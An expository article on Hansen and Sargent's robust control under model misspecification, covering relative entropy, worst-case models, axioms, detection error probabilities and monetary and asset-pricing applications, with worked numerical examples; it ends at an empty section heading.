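# Hansen and Sargent's robust control under model misspecification and its use for AI policy

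## Why Hansen and Sargent brought doubt about models into macroeconomics

Robust control under model misspecification is a method for choosing a policy when the decision maker has a working model of the consequences but does not fully trust it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed it from the mid-1990s onwards, borrowing from engineers who had to control machinery they did not fully understand. The decision maker looks for a policy that does acceptably well across the models that resemble the working one, and accepts a somewhat worse result if the working model is right. Economists have applied the method to monetary policy, saving, asset prices and climate change. Decisions about advanced artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty, since governments and companies have to act on models with little data behind them.

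In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001), Hansen and Sargent define a model as a probability distribution over a sequence. A central bank's model might be a single equation in which next quarter's inflation depends on this quarter's inflation, the interest rate and a random shock. Given a rule for setting the interest rate, the equation yields a probability for every path that inflation could take over the coming years. The bank scores each path, giving distant years less weight, and averages the scores using the model's probabilities. It does the same for other rules and adopts the one with the highest average, but that rule may not be the best one for the actual economy if the equation is wrong.

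### Rational expectations and the missing doubts

The people in macroeconomic models also make forecasts. A firm invests today because of what it expects to earn later, so the economist has to specify what it expects. John Muth in 1961 and Robert Lucas in 1972 proposed rational expectations, which became the dominant approach in the field. It assumes that the people in the model forecast with the same probabilities that the model generates. Solving such a model means finding a fixed point, where the beliefs people are assumed to hold produce an economy that matches those beliefs. In his Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, Hansen (2013) thought that the hypothesis's role in policy analysis was perhaps the most important thing about it. Economists can use it to compare policies without assuming that the government will keep fooling people systematically.

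Hansen and Sargent had helped to build this programme. In 1980 they worked out the restrictions that rational expectations places on data, in Hansen's first full-length publication. It came to bother them that economists treat their own models as approximations but assume that the households and firms inside a model know it to be true. Economists run specification tests, and they strip seasonal swings out of the data because they suspect that the model handles those swings badly. Some of them, the "calibrators", say openly that they want to match only selected facts. Hansen and Sargent argued in 2001 that this asymmetry goes against the purpose of rational expectations, which was to put the economist and the people in the model on the same footing.

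The usual defence of rational expectations is that people would eventually notice a gap between their beliefs and the facts. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, replied that this defence assumes people start with an infinite history of observations. Real investors, like economists, have a finite record, which fits several rival models. Waiting for more data does not help, they argued, because the worrying alternatives would take so much data to rule out that someone who discounts the future accepts the doubt as permanent. This last argument is persuasive for an economy's long-run growth rate, but much less so for anything that yields fresh evidence every day.

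Hansen and Sargent were also motivated by asset prices, which rational expectations models explain poorly. To account for the extra return that investors demand on risky assets, economists using these models often have to assume that investors dislike risk enormously. If investors distrust their probabilities, part of what looks like dislike of risk may be doubt. Hansen concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in the data, so asset prices alone cannot prove that investors have such doubts.

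### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

A traveller deciding when to leave for the airport can face three kinds of uncertainty. If years of records show that the drive takes more than an hour on one day in ten, and she trusts those odds, she faces only risk, which is uncertainty about outcomes when their probabilities are known. If two navigation apps quote different odds and she has no good way to decide how much weight each deserves, she faces ambiguity. She may also suspect that both apps were built from past traffic data and are wrong today in some way she can't identify, which is misspecification. Averaging the apps' odds is one response to ambiguity, but it doesn't address misspecification, because there may be no way to weight two wrong forecasts that produces a right one.

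These definitions follow Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, which connects them to what climate scientists call "deep uncertainty", meaning situations where ambiguity and misspecification matter as well as risk. Hansen pictures ambiguity and risk as a two-stage lottery. The first draw picks the model, and the second picks the outcome using that model's probabilities. Anyone willing to assign probabilities to the models can average the two stages into one, leaving only risk. People have long disagreed about whether a sensible person should do this.

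### From Knight to the max-min rule

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which a probability distribution can describe, from uncertainty, which no distribution can. He thought that entrepreneurs earned their profits by bearing uncertainty. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage undercut the distinction by proving that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of consistency behaves as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. Savage had reservations, and a few years later he wrote to the philosopher Karl Popper that he would gladly adopt a good mathematical model of "vagueness and indecision" but despaired of finding one.

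In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that no single probability can explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and they also prefer the known urn when betting on black. The first preference implies that the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half, and the second implies the same for black, but the two chances have to add up to one.

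Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed axioms in 1989 that allow such choices. Their decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one. She follows the max-min rule, which picks the action whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest. Whichever colour she bets on, she values a bet on the unknown urn at the least favourable composition she considers plausible, so she prefers the known urn for either colour.

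Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer had already recommended a similar worst-case strategy for choosing monetary indicators in 1967, arguing that policy makers, unlike theorists, cannot assume they have reliable knowledge of the economy. The axioms do not specify which distributions belong in the set, and choosing them is most of the problem in applied work.

### What the engineers had found

Until about 1975, control theorists designed rules for steering a system assuming that their model of it was correct. Then they found that some of these rules performed much worse in practice than they should have, so they began to design rules for a set of models close to an approximate one. In H-infinity control, one branch of this work, the designer limits the damage that any disturbance of a given size can do, without assigning probabilities to the disturbances.

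Risk-sensitive control, which David Jacobson introduced in 1973 and Peter Whittle extended, uses a single model but takes the exponential of the total loss before averaging, so that very bad outcomes get disproportionate weight. Jacobson and Whittle noticed that the resulting rules can match those designed for worst-case disturbances. A planner who trusts her model but has an extra dislike of bad outcomes can therefore make the same decisions as a planner with ordinary tastes who distrusts the model. This equivalence led Hansen and Sargent from risk-sensitive control to robust control.

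Economists adopted robust control late. Hansen and Sargent attribute this to timing, since macroeconomists were importing the version of control theory that assumes a correct model just as engineers were growing uneasy with it. Chatelain and Ralf (2020) give a harsher account in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*. They argue that Lucas and his allies took from control theory only the tools that supported fixed rules against discretionary policy, which delayed the arrival of robust control. Both accounts could be true. Sargent was a leading figure in Lucas's school, and his later work on robustness at least partly revises its assumptions.

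### Measuring how far a model lies from the baseline

A decision maker needs a measure of distance to say which models are "near" the baseline, their best available model. Hansen and Sargent chose relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a run of data under the alternative model divided by its probability under the baseline. The average covers all the data the alternative could produce, with each run weighted by its probability under the alternative. Relative entropy is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

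In a simple example, with illustrative numbers that are not Hansen and Sargent's, the baseline model is a fair coin. An alternative model in which heads comes up 55% of the time has a relative entropy of about 0.005 per toss, and one in which heads comes up 90% of the time has about 0.37. Over 20 tosses these add up to 0.1 and 7.4. If the alternative is true, the odds in its favor after 20 tosses are typically about 1.1 to 1 for the 55% coin and about 1,600 to 1 for the 90% coin. Twenty tosses are therefore nearly always enough to detect the heavy bias, but they provide almost no evidence about the slight one.

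Relative entropy suits this purpose mainly because it measures how hard it is to tell two models apart with data. A decision maker has more reason to fear models that her data cannot separate from the baseline than models the data already exclude. Anderson and colleagues describe the feared errors as ones that random shocks obscure. In the central bank's model, for instance, shocks to inflation average zero whatever has happened before. Suppose they actually average slightly above zero after a period of high inflation. Noise can hide this for years, during which inflation lasts longer than the bank's rule allows for, so an error that is small in relative entropy can still be harmful.

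The measure also limits which alternatives a planner can consider. If an alternative has finite relative entropy, any event that is impossible under the baseline is impossible under the alternative too. A planner can therefore use these alternatives to make a rare disaster more likely only if the baseline already gives it some probability.

### The imagined opponent

Even a small neighbourhood contains infinitely many models, so nobody can test a policy against each one. Hansen and Sargent instead imagine an opponent who responds to the planner's policy by choosing the nearby model under which it performs worst. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, describes the opponent as a model chooser used to construct bounds on performance. A policy that gives a tolerable result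 under the worst model in the neighbourhood does at least as well under all the others.

The opponent responds to a particular policy, so its response shows where that policy is weak. If a traveller plans to drive to the airport with ten minutes to spare, the opponent makes motorway accidents a little more common, and if the traveller plans to take the train, it makes signals fail more often. The response also depends on what the planner wants. In Hansen and Sargent's *Robust Control of Forward-Looking Models* (2003), a leader and followers share a baseline model and all doubt it, but they arrive at different worst-case models because their goals differ.

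None of this assumes that nature is hostile. In *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, Hansen (2026) states that the worst-case probabilities do not represent the policy maker's beliefs. But the planner has to limit the opponent, who would otherwise choose ruin under every policy and leave her unable to tell which policy to prefer. Hansen and Sargent set this limit with either a cap on relative entropy or a penalty for each unit of it.

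### The papers and the book

The work started with a technical fix to risk-sensitive control. When earlier authors added discounting, the planner's extra caution faded over time and its decision rule gradually returned to the ordinary one. Hansen and Sargent's *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* (1995, reprinted 2014) reformulated the problem so that the caution persists. That paper still treated the caution as an attitude to risk. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, applied the idea to a model of saving and asset prices and reinterpreted the caution as a response to Knight's uncertainty. In place of an abstract, they printed a sentence from Descartes about a powerful "malignant being" set on deceiving him.

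Two articles from 2001 made the general case. In *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent connected the engineers' methods with Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory for a wide audience of economists. *Acknowledging Misspecification* set out the complaint about rational expectations and tried robust rules on a small model of monetary policy. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) made the connection exact by treating the models around the baseline as the set of distributions in the max-min rule. This gave applied economists a way to specify the set, which the axioms had left open. Anderson and colleagues added a statistical test of how large the set should be.

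Critics objected that a planner with such preferences might later want to abandon her own plan. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006) showed in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* that several versions of the game against the opponent, some played once at the start and others played afresh at each date, lead to identical decision rules. They called these rules dynamically consistent "in a useful sense", and so partly conceded the critics' point. *Robustness* (Hansen and Sargent, 2008) gathered the theory into one volume and extended it to problems with several decision makers and to variables that nobody observes directly.

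Most of this work does not distinguish ambiguity from misspecification. The 2001 article on misspecification, for example, calls its set of nearby models an expression of "model ambiguity". Hansen and Sargent separated the two in papers of 2022 and 2024, and Hansen has since worked with Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci on axioms for the distinction. In the newer formulation, the planner sets one penalty for doubts about how to weight the candidate models and another for doubts about the models themselves.

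## How to set up and solve a robust decision problem

To set up a robust decision problem, the planner writes down a payoff u for every outcome of every action, and a baseline model p that gives each outcome a probability. She then limits which alternative models q an imagined opponent may substitute for p, and picks the action whose lowest expected payoff across those models is highest.

In an example with invented numbers, a bold policy pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1, while a cautious policy always pays 5. The bold policy has an expected payoff of 7, so a planner who trusts the baseline probabilities chooses it. The robust planner suspects the probability of the loss is higher than 0.1 but doesn't know how much higher.

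### A cap or a price

Write E_q[u] for the average payoff under the alternative model q, and R(q, p) for the relative entropy of q from the baseline. Under constraint preferences, the planner caps relative entropy at some number η (eta) and values an action at

the minimum of E_q[u], over all q with R(q, p) ≤ η.

Under multiplier preferences, the opponent may pick any model but pays a price θ (theta) for each unit of relative entropy. The value of the action is

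the minimum of E_q[u] + θ R(q, p), over all q.

The penalty is added to the planner's payoff because the opponent is trying to make the total small, so a positive penalty discourages it from straying far from the baseline. If θ is infinite, the opponent cannot depart from the baseline, and the value is the ordinary expected payoff. As θ falls towards zero, the value approaches the worst payoff that has positive probability under the baseline. θ is in the same units as payoffs, so if the planner doubles every payoff, she must also double θ to keep her choices unchanged.

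Constraint preferences are easy to explain because they apply the max-min rule to one particular set of models. Economists mostly use multiplier preferences in applications because they are easier to solve, as Strzalecki (2011) notes in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*. Both versions balance best guesses against bad outcomes. Hansen and Sargent warn in their online textbook that a planner who looks only at best guesses ignores dangers worth considering, while one who looks only at bad outcomes may adopt extreme policies that do poorly in normal times.

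### Finding the worst-case model

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, with baseline probabilities p_i and payoffs u_i. Under multiplier preferences the opponent picks probabilities q_i, which must add up to one, to minimise the sum of q_i u_i + θ q_i log(q_i/p_i). At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot lower the total. The derivative u_i + θ log(q_i/p_i) + θ therefore has to be the same for every outcome, which means that log(q_i/p_i) equals −u_i/θ plus a constant. Hence

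q_i = p_i exp(−u_i/θ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−u/θ)].

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The worst-case model tilts the baseline probabilities towards outcomes with low payoffs, and tilts them more when θ is low. Hansen and Sargent cite a source that calls this tilting a statistical version of Murphy's law.

To find the value of the action, put the solution back into the objective. The log ratio is now −u_i/θ − log Z, so θ times its average under q is −E_q[u] − θ log Z. Adding E_q[u] cancels the first term and leaves

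value = −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)].

This formula uses only the baseline probabilities, so the planner never has to search through alternative models one by one. For the bold policy it gives these results:

| Penalty θ | Worst-case probability of the bad outcome | Expected payoff under the worst case | Penalty term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.10 | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 6.09 | 0.47 | 6.56 |
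| 30 | 0.23 | 3.04 | 2.20 | 5.24 |
| 27 | 0.25 | 2.43 | 2.56 | 4.99 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −10.72 | 10.04 | −0.68 |

The cautious policy yields 5 in either case, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the probabilities, and the policy's value is 5 for every θ. The planner therefore prefers the bold policy when θ is 30 and the cautious one when θ is 10, and her preference switches near θ = 27.

### Why the two criteria switch at different points

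With only two outcomes, a single number specifies an alternative model: the probability b of the bad outcome. The bold policy's expected payoff is 10 − 30b, which falls to 5 when b reaches 1/6. The relative entropy of that model is (1/6) log(1.667) + (5/6) log(0.926), or about 0.021. A planner with constraint preferences switches to the cautious policy once her cap on relative entropy exceeds this value.

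The worst-case probability at the switch is 1/6 under constraint preferences and about 1/4 under multiplier preferences. The difference comes from the penalty term. Under constraint preferences the value is the expected payoff in the worst case, and the planner switches when it drops to 5. Under multiplier preferences she adds the penalty to that payoff. When b is about 0.25, the expected payoff has fallen to about 2.4, but a penalty of about 2.6 brings the total to 5.

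Hansen and colleagues showed how caps and penalties correspond. The θ that matches a cap is the cap's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the worst-case payoff falls as the cap loosens. A cap of 0.021 matches a θ of about 51, and both give the bold policy a worst-case probability of 1/6. Yet the planner with a θ of 51 values the bold policy at 6.07 and still chooses it. The two kinds of planner make matching choices only if it doesn't matter whether the planner or the opponent moves first, and that condition fails when the planner must choose a single policy and can't mix the two.

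It holds if she can divide her resources between the policies and receive the weighted average of their payoffs. At a θ of 30, her best division puts 59% into the bold policy. That division is worth 5.63, more than either policy alone, and its worst-case probability is exactly 1/6. For any θ below 51, that probability stays at 1/6 and the bold share is proportional to θ. The gap between 1/4 and 1/6 therefore arises from having to choose a single policy, and a worst-case probability from a multiplier calculation is a poor guide to how likely the bad outcome must be before caution is the better choice.

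### When the penalty is too low

Some problems have no solution if θ is too small. Suppose the payoff is −aX²/2, where X is a normally distributed shock with mean zero and variance s². The value formula requires the baseline average of exp(aX²/2θ). The tails of the normal distribution shrink like exp(−X²/2s²), so this average is finite only if θ is greater than a s². Above that breakdown point, the worst-case model is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s²/(1 − a s²/θ), and the value is (θ/2) log(1 − a s²/θ). With a = 1 and s² = 4, the worst-case variance is 8 when θ is 8 and 20 when θ is 5. When θ is 4, the value is minus infinity.

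The breakdown occurs because the planner's loss and the opponent's penalty both grow roughly in proportion to the variance when it is large. Each extra unit of variance lowers the planner's payoff by a/2, while the penalty for that unit approaches θ/(2s²). When θ is below as², the loss from each extra unit always exceeds the penalty, so the opponent raises the variance without limit. If this happens under every available action, they all have a value of minus infinity and the planner cannot rank them.

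A robust problem does not break down at any positive θ if its payoff is linear in a normal shock. In an example from Hansen and Sargent, the worst-case model moves the mean of the shock in the harmful direction but does not change its variance. The robust value is lower than the expected payoff under the baseline by the payoff's variance divided by 2θ. In another of their examples, a forecaster with a normal baseline wants a small squared error. The worst-case model raises the variance but does not change the conditional mean, so the robust forecast is the same as the ordinary one.

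### Events that the baseline rules out

Each worst-case probability q_i is the baseline probability p_i times a tilting factor, so an event with zero baseline probability also has zero worst-case probability, however low the penalty is. An alternative that gave the event positive probability would have infinite relative entropy.

Suppose the bold policy could also lead to a loss of 1,000. If the baseline gives this disaster zero probability, the policy's multiplier value at a θ of 30 is still 5.24. If the baseline gives it one chance in a million, the expected payoff falls by only about 0.001, but the multiplier value falls to about −585. Even with one chance in a trillion, the multiplier value is −171. The method therefore offers no protection against a disaster that the baseline leaves out. If the baseline includes the disaster, the answer can depend on a tiny probability that nobody knows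 how to estimate.

Hansen and Sargent discuss several measures related to relative entropy, but they set all of them to infinity when an alternative model gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the baseline. Switching among these measures therefore doesn't help. Hansen and Sargent also mention Wasserstein distances, which depend on how far probability has to move from one outcome to another and so can stay finite in this case. But Wasserstein distances lack the direct link to likelihood ratio tests that made relative entropy attractive.

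### Decisions that unfold over time

When decisions follow one another, the planner and the opponent play a round at every date. Let V(x) be the value of being in situation x, for instance a given level of inflation and unemployment. The planner chooses an action a, the opponent tilts the probabilities of next period's situation x′, and V(x′) plays the part that the payoff played before. With a discount factor β, the recursive problem is

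V(x) = maximum over a of { u(x, a) − βθ log E_p[exp(−V(x′)/θ)] }.

The planner can solve it by starting from a guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. A cap on relative entropy makes this harder, because she then has to keep track of how much of the cap the opponent has left. Hansen and colleagues set up the game in continuous time, where the limit on impossible events means that the opponent can change the average direction in which the economy drifts but not the volatility of the shocks, since a change in volatility would have infinite relative entropy. For problems with quadratic payoffs and linear dynamics, Hansen and Sargent found in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that the planner can first optimise as if she knew the future, exactly as in the ordinary problem, and that her doubts affect only the forecasts she then plugs in.

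### What the axioms say

So far, the case for these criteria is that they are tractable and sound prudent. Decision theorists also look for axioms, which are simple conditions on choices that a sensible person might accept, and work out which criteria satisfy them.

In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave axioms for a broad family of preferences, which they called variational preferences. Their decision maker chooses among acts, and an act specifies a lottery with known odds for each possible state of the world. Four of the axioms are standard: she can rank all acts consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, she prefers an act that is better in every state, and she is not indifferent between everything. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is about hedging. If she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them with known odds at least as much as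 either.

The remaining axiom, weak certainty independence, is the distinctive one. If the planner prefers one act to another when she mixes each with a sure thing in the same proportion, her preference must not reverse when she replaces that sure thing with a different one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom for the max-min rule is stronger, because it also requires that changing the proportion not reverse her preference. Multiplier preferences violate this stronger axiom. At a θ of 10, the planner in the example refuses to put all her resources into the bold policy, but she would put a tenth of them into it, since that mixture is worth 5.16, compared with 5 for the cautious policy alone. This seems reasonable, because an error in the model matters less when the stakes are small.

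Choices that satisfy all six axioms maximise the minimum, over models q, of E_q[u] + c(q), where c is a convex penalty function that is zero for at least one model. These choices follow the max-min rule if c is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it, and multiplier preferences if c is θ times relative entropy.

Strzalecki showed that adding Savage's sure-thing principle forces c to be θ times relative entropy, given a technical continuity condition and at least three separate events that matter to the decision maker. Under this principle, if two acts give the same result unless some event occurs, that shared result should not affect which of them she prefers. The finding is surprising because the principle does not involve distances between models.

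A planner's choices reveal this kind of doubt only when she compares a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds. When no act involves known odds, her choices cannot separate doubt from a stronger dislike of risk, because of the equivalence that Jacobson and Whittle noticed. For example, if a bet on a colour in Ellsberg's urns pays 10 or nothing and θ is 10, she values the bet at 5 on the urn with known odds and at 3.8 on the other, whichever colour she backs.

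### Doubt about priors and doubt about likelihoods

The multiplier criterion of 2001 had inspired the axioms of Maccheroni and his colleagues and those of Strzalecki. Hansen and Sargent had been worried about likelihoods, the probabilities that a given model assigns to outcomes. They later concluded that both sets of axioms instead express doubt about priors, the weights that the decision maker places on the models themselves.

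Doubting the prior and doubting the likelihoods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the planner has two models of the bold policy and gives each a prior weight of one half. The first puts the probability of the bad outcome at 0.05 and the second at 0.15, so the expected payoffs are 8.5 and 5.5. If she doubts only her prior, the worst case is that all the weight belongs on the second model. The bold policy is still worth at least 5.5, so she chooses it however low θ is. If she doubts the likelihoods, she fears that 0.05 and 0.15 may both be too low. When θ is 10, the average of her two penalised values is about −0.1, and she chooses the cautious policy.

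The finding depends on what counts as a state of the world. For Hansen and Sargent, a state is a parameter that identifies which model is right, so a penalty on probabilities over states is a penalty on priors. If a state is an outcome instead, the same axioms do yield the original criterion. Hansen and Sargent's reinterpretation therefore does not change the theorems, but the theorems' implications depend on the definition of a state, so anyone who cites the axioms to defend a robust policy has to say what the states are.

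Hansen and Sargent argue that a planner would rule out many of the errors she fears if she treated doubt about likelihoods as only doubt about a prior over a much larger collection of models, as a Bayesian might. They reason that the models near a baseline form an infinite-dimensional space, and that any prior over such a space gives zero probability to a large part of it.

### Several models, none of them trusted

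A later criterion starts from a whole set of models instead of a single baseline. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, have in mind a policy maker with several climate models, each resting on scientific reasoning and each a simplification. They call these structured models. Around them lie unstructured models, which have no scientific rationale and serve only to represent ways in which the structured ones could be wrong. If P is the set of structured models, the value of an action is

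the minimum over all q of { E_q[u] + the minimum over p in P of c(q, p) }.

The opponent may again choose any model, and the penalty c depends on the distance to the nearest structured one. When c is θ times relative entropy, the planner can compute the action's multiplier value under each structured model and take the lowest. With a single structured model, this criterion reduces to multiplier preferences. With several models and an infinite θ, the opponent can use only the structured models, and the criterion becomes the max-min rule. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues conclude that a max-min planner dislikes ambiguity but does not fear misspecification.

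In this example, the planner gives up the bold policy only when the criterion includes both doubts. The max-min rule, applied to the models with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, gives the bold policy a value of 5.5, and she chooses it. Multiplier preferences with a baseline of 0.1 and a θ of 30 give it 5.24, and she still chooses it. The combined criterion, with the same two models and the same θ, gives it 3.12, and she chooses the cautious policy instead.

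The axioms behind this criterion use two rankings of actions. The first includes only comparisons that hold under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification, so it leaves many pairs of actions unranked. The second describes the planner's actual choices and ranks every pair. They are connected by a condition called caution, under which the planner chooses a sure payoff over an uncertain action unless the first ranking places the uncertain action higher. Caution is the most debatable of the axioms because it produces the minimum over structured models. A single far-fetched model in P can then determine the choice, even if the planner thinks that model very unlikely. The paper also develops less extreme criteria, including a Bayesian one that lets her weight the models.

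A set of models also lets the planner consider events that her main model treats as impossible. The opponent can use any event that has positive probability under at least one structured model, so if she fears a disaster that her main model omits, she can add a model that includes it. Under the cautious criterion, though, the added model may determine the value of every action that exposes her to the disaster.

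## How to choose the amount of doubt and check the result

In the example of the bold and cautious policies, the planner's choice depended on θ, the penalty she puts on each unit of relative entropy. The axioms do not determine θ, and few people could say whether 20 or 40 is reasonable. Anderson and colleagues therefore translate θ into a quantity that is easier to judge, the detection error probability. This is the chance that a statistical test, given a realistic amount of data, would pick the wrong model when choosing between the worst-case model and the baseline.

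### How hard the worst case is to reject

The analyst picks a trial value of θ and solves the robust problem, which gives her a worst-case model. She then simulates many data sets from the baseline model, each as long as her actual record, and counts how often the likelihood ratio favours the worst-case model. She does the same with data simulated from the worst-case model, counting how often the ratio favours the baseline, and averages the two error rates. If the average is near one half, the test does no better than chance, so her data give her no grounds for dismissing the worst case. If it is near zero, her data would almost certainly have revealed the worst case already. She is then guarding against a model she can rule out, so she raises θ and tries again.

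In the example, the baseline probability of the bad outcome is 0.1, and the two policies have equal expected payoffs when it is 1/6. With no past trials of the bold policy, a test between 0.1 and 1/6 errs half the time. After 20 independent trials, the likelihood ratio favours 1/6 if the bad outcome has occurred at least three times. A test using this rule wrongly chooses 1/6 in 32% of cases when the true probability is 0.1, and wrongly chooses 0.1 in 33% of cases when it is 1/6, so the detection error probability is about 0.33. After 100 trials it is about 0.16.

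The planner can also start from a target error rate and work out θ from it. Suppose she guards only against worst cases that a test would get wrong at least 10% of the time. With 20 trials, this allows a worst-case probability of up to about one third, which corresponds to a θ of about 20, and she chooses the cautious policy. With 100 trials, it allows only about 0.19, which corresponds to a θ of about 40, and she chooses the bold policy. With no trials, every θ meets the target, so the procedure doesn't limit her doubt.

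The 10% target is a judgement, though it is probably easier to argue about than a value of θ. A more serious limitation is that the procedure uses only the length of the record, so a planner whose baseline has fitted the past badly gets the same θ as one whose baseline has fitted it well.

### Doubt in place of extreme risk aversion

Anderson and colleagues also found a close link between detection errors and asset prices. When investors doubt their model, the worst case they consider has a different average for the shocks to the economy, and this difference adds to the return they demand for bearing those shocks. An economist can therefore ask how much of the observed premium on shares comes from doubts that investors cannot resolve with the data.

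Francisco Barillas, Hansen and Sargent did this in 2009. They were responding to Thomas Tallarini, who had shown in 2000 that a standard model could match both the premium on shares and the low return on safe bonds if investors had a risk aversion coefficient of about 50. Someone with that coefficient would give up almost 9% of her consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%. Lucas objected that nobody had found risk aversion anywhere near this high in people's portfolios or insurance choices.

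QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture that rebuilds the study, sets out the calculation. Investors have a risk aversion of only 1, but they doubt a baseline in which consumption grows by about 2% a year, with random shocks that have permanent effects. They have 235 quarters of data, the length of the postwar American record. If the worst case lowers the average quarterly shock by w standard deviations, the detection error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −w√235/2. For an error of 10%, w is about 0.17, which lowers annual growth from 2% to about 1.65%. Over 60 years this would leave consumption about 18% lower, yet a test on the whole postwar record would miss the difference one time in ten. Investors with this much doubt price assets as if they had a risk aversion of 34.

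So modest doubt can explain most, but not all, of the reward for risk that would otherwise require very high risk aversion. A coefficient of 34 yields about two thirds of the reward seen in the data. Matching the data fully takes a coefficient of about 50, which lowers the detection error probability to about 3%. Investors would then have to fear a model that a statistical test on 235 quarters of data would rule out about 97 times in 100, and that much doubt is harder to describe as modest.

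The study also changes the estimated cost of economic fluctuations. At the 10% level, QuantEcon calculates that an investor who trusted the baseline would give up about 0.25% of her consumption to eliminate the fluctuations, while one who doubted it would give up between 8% and 9% to eliminate both the fluctuations and the doubt.

The study also shows why economists should not carry a value of θ from one model to another. If shocks to consumption fade slowly instead of lasting forever, θ has to be about one fifth as large to produce the same detection error probability. To compare models on equal terms, economists should hold that probability fixed and let θ vary.

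### Robust monetary policy is often aggressive

William Brainard made the classic argument in 1967 that a central bank that doubts its model should move more cautiously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank wants to lower inflation by one point and each unit of tightening lowers it by b points, where b has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the bank tightens by x, its expected squared miss is (1 − x)² + 0.25x². The second term grows with x because a larger move magnifies the effect of the uncertainty about b. The best choice is x = 0.8, whereas a bank certain of b would choose x = 1. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, summed up the lesson as working out the best move and then doing less.

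The result changes if the bank knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and applies the max-min rule. At x = 0.8 it could miss by as much as 0.6 points, if b is 0.5. At x = 1 the largest possible miss is 0.5 points in either direction, so the bank makes the full move, just as it would if it had no doubt about b.

When decisions unfold over time, robust rules often respond more strongly than ordinary ones. The bank's imagined opponent can do the most damage by making inflation more persistent than the baseline implies, so the bank acts early and forcefully. Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams studied this pattern in a small model of the American economy in 2003 and concluded that the aggressiveness probably came from overemphasizing uncertainty about slow movements in the economy. An opponent with a general allowance of relative entropy can use nearly all of it on such movements, whether or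 not they are what the bank knows least about.

In the same year, Andrew Levin and John Williams criticised most work on robust policy for assuming a single baseline and a neighbourhood around it. Economists disagree about the basic structure of the economy, and a rule designed around one model can do very badly in another. That disagreement has lasted. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews attempts to estimate how strongly inflation responds to slack in the economy and finds that each generation's estimate rested on assumptions that the next one relaxed. The criterion with several structured models, described in the previous section, partly answers Levin and Williams's criticism, but it covers only the rival models that someone has thought to include.

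Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), in *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, directly compared ways of handling doubt. They used Sargent's account of American inflation in the 1970s, in which the central bank re-estimates its model every quarter and misreads the result as a favourable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the bank tries to exploit this apparent trade-off, inflation rises until the trade-off disappears. Later, a run of shocks leads the bank to bring inflation down, and the cycle begins again.

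Tetlow and von zur Muehlen gave this bank three ways to account for its uncertainty. A Bayesian bank, which treated its parameters as random with known variances, did little better than one that ignored uncertainty. A bank that played against an unrestricted opponent, as in Hansen and Sargent's approach, made the inflation cycles worse. Results improved only when the bank placed bounds on particular parameters, and then only for some bounds. They concluded that a policy maker needs some idea of where the model is wrong. Their economy has a specific flaw built in, which favours methods aimed at that flaw, but the result is still a reason not to treat a general-purpose robust rule as a safe default. A robust policy may respond more or less strongly than the ordinary one, depending on which errors the planner allows for.

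### The belief behind a robust rule

Christopher Sims raised a more general objection in 2001. A worst-case rule is usually the same rule an ordinary planner would choose if she held some particular belief. That belief may be absurd, and a planner who looks only at the rule may never notice. She could then act as if a remote danger were nearly certain while giving little thought to a more likely one.

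Hansen and Sargent respond by computing the worst-case belief and examining it. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this check for worst-case rules in 1952. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, using the worst-case probabilities to judge whether a given amount of doubt is plausible and to find which doubts most affect the policy.

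In the running example, a planner who can divide her resources between the two policies acts as if the probability of the bad outcome were 1/6, for any θ below 51. That belief is hard to reject after 20 trials, but it would be unreasonable after 1,000, because a test between 0.1 and 1/6 would then be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

The check can fail if she has to choose one policy outright. The opponent can't make the cautious policy do worse by changing the model, so that policy's worst-case model is the baseline. But the bold policy does better under the baseline, so the baseline can't explain why she chose the cautious one. To understand her choice, she has to inspect the worst case for the bold policy.

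Anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal to Sims, because the planner still ends up judging whether a probability distribution is believable, as a Bayesian would have asked her to do at the start. But she gains a short list of places to look, because the worst case departs most from the baseline in the places where errors would hurt her most.

### Doubt that responds to evidence

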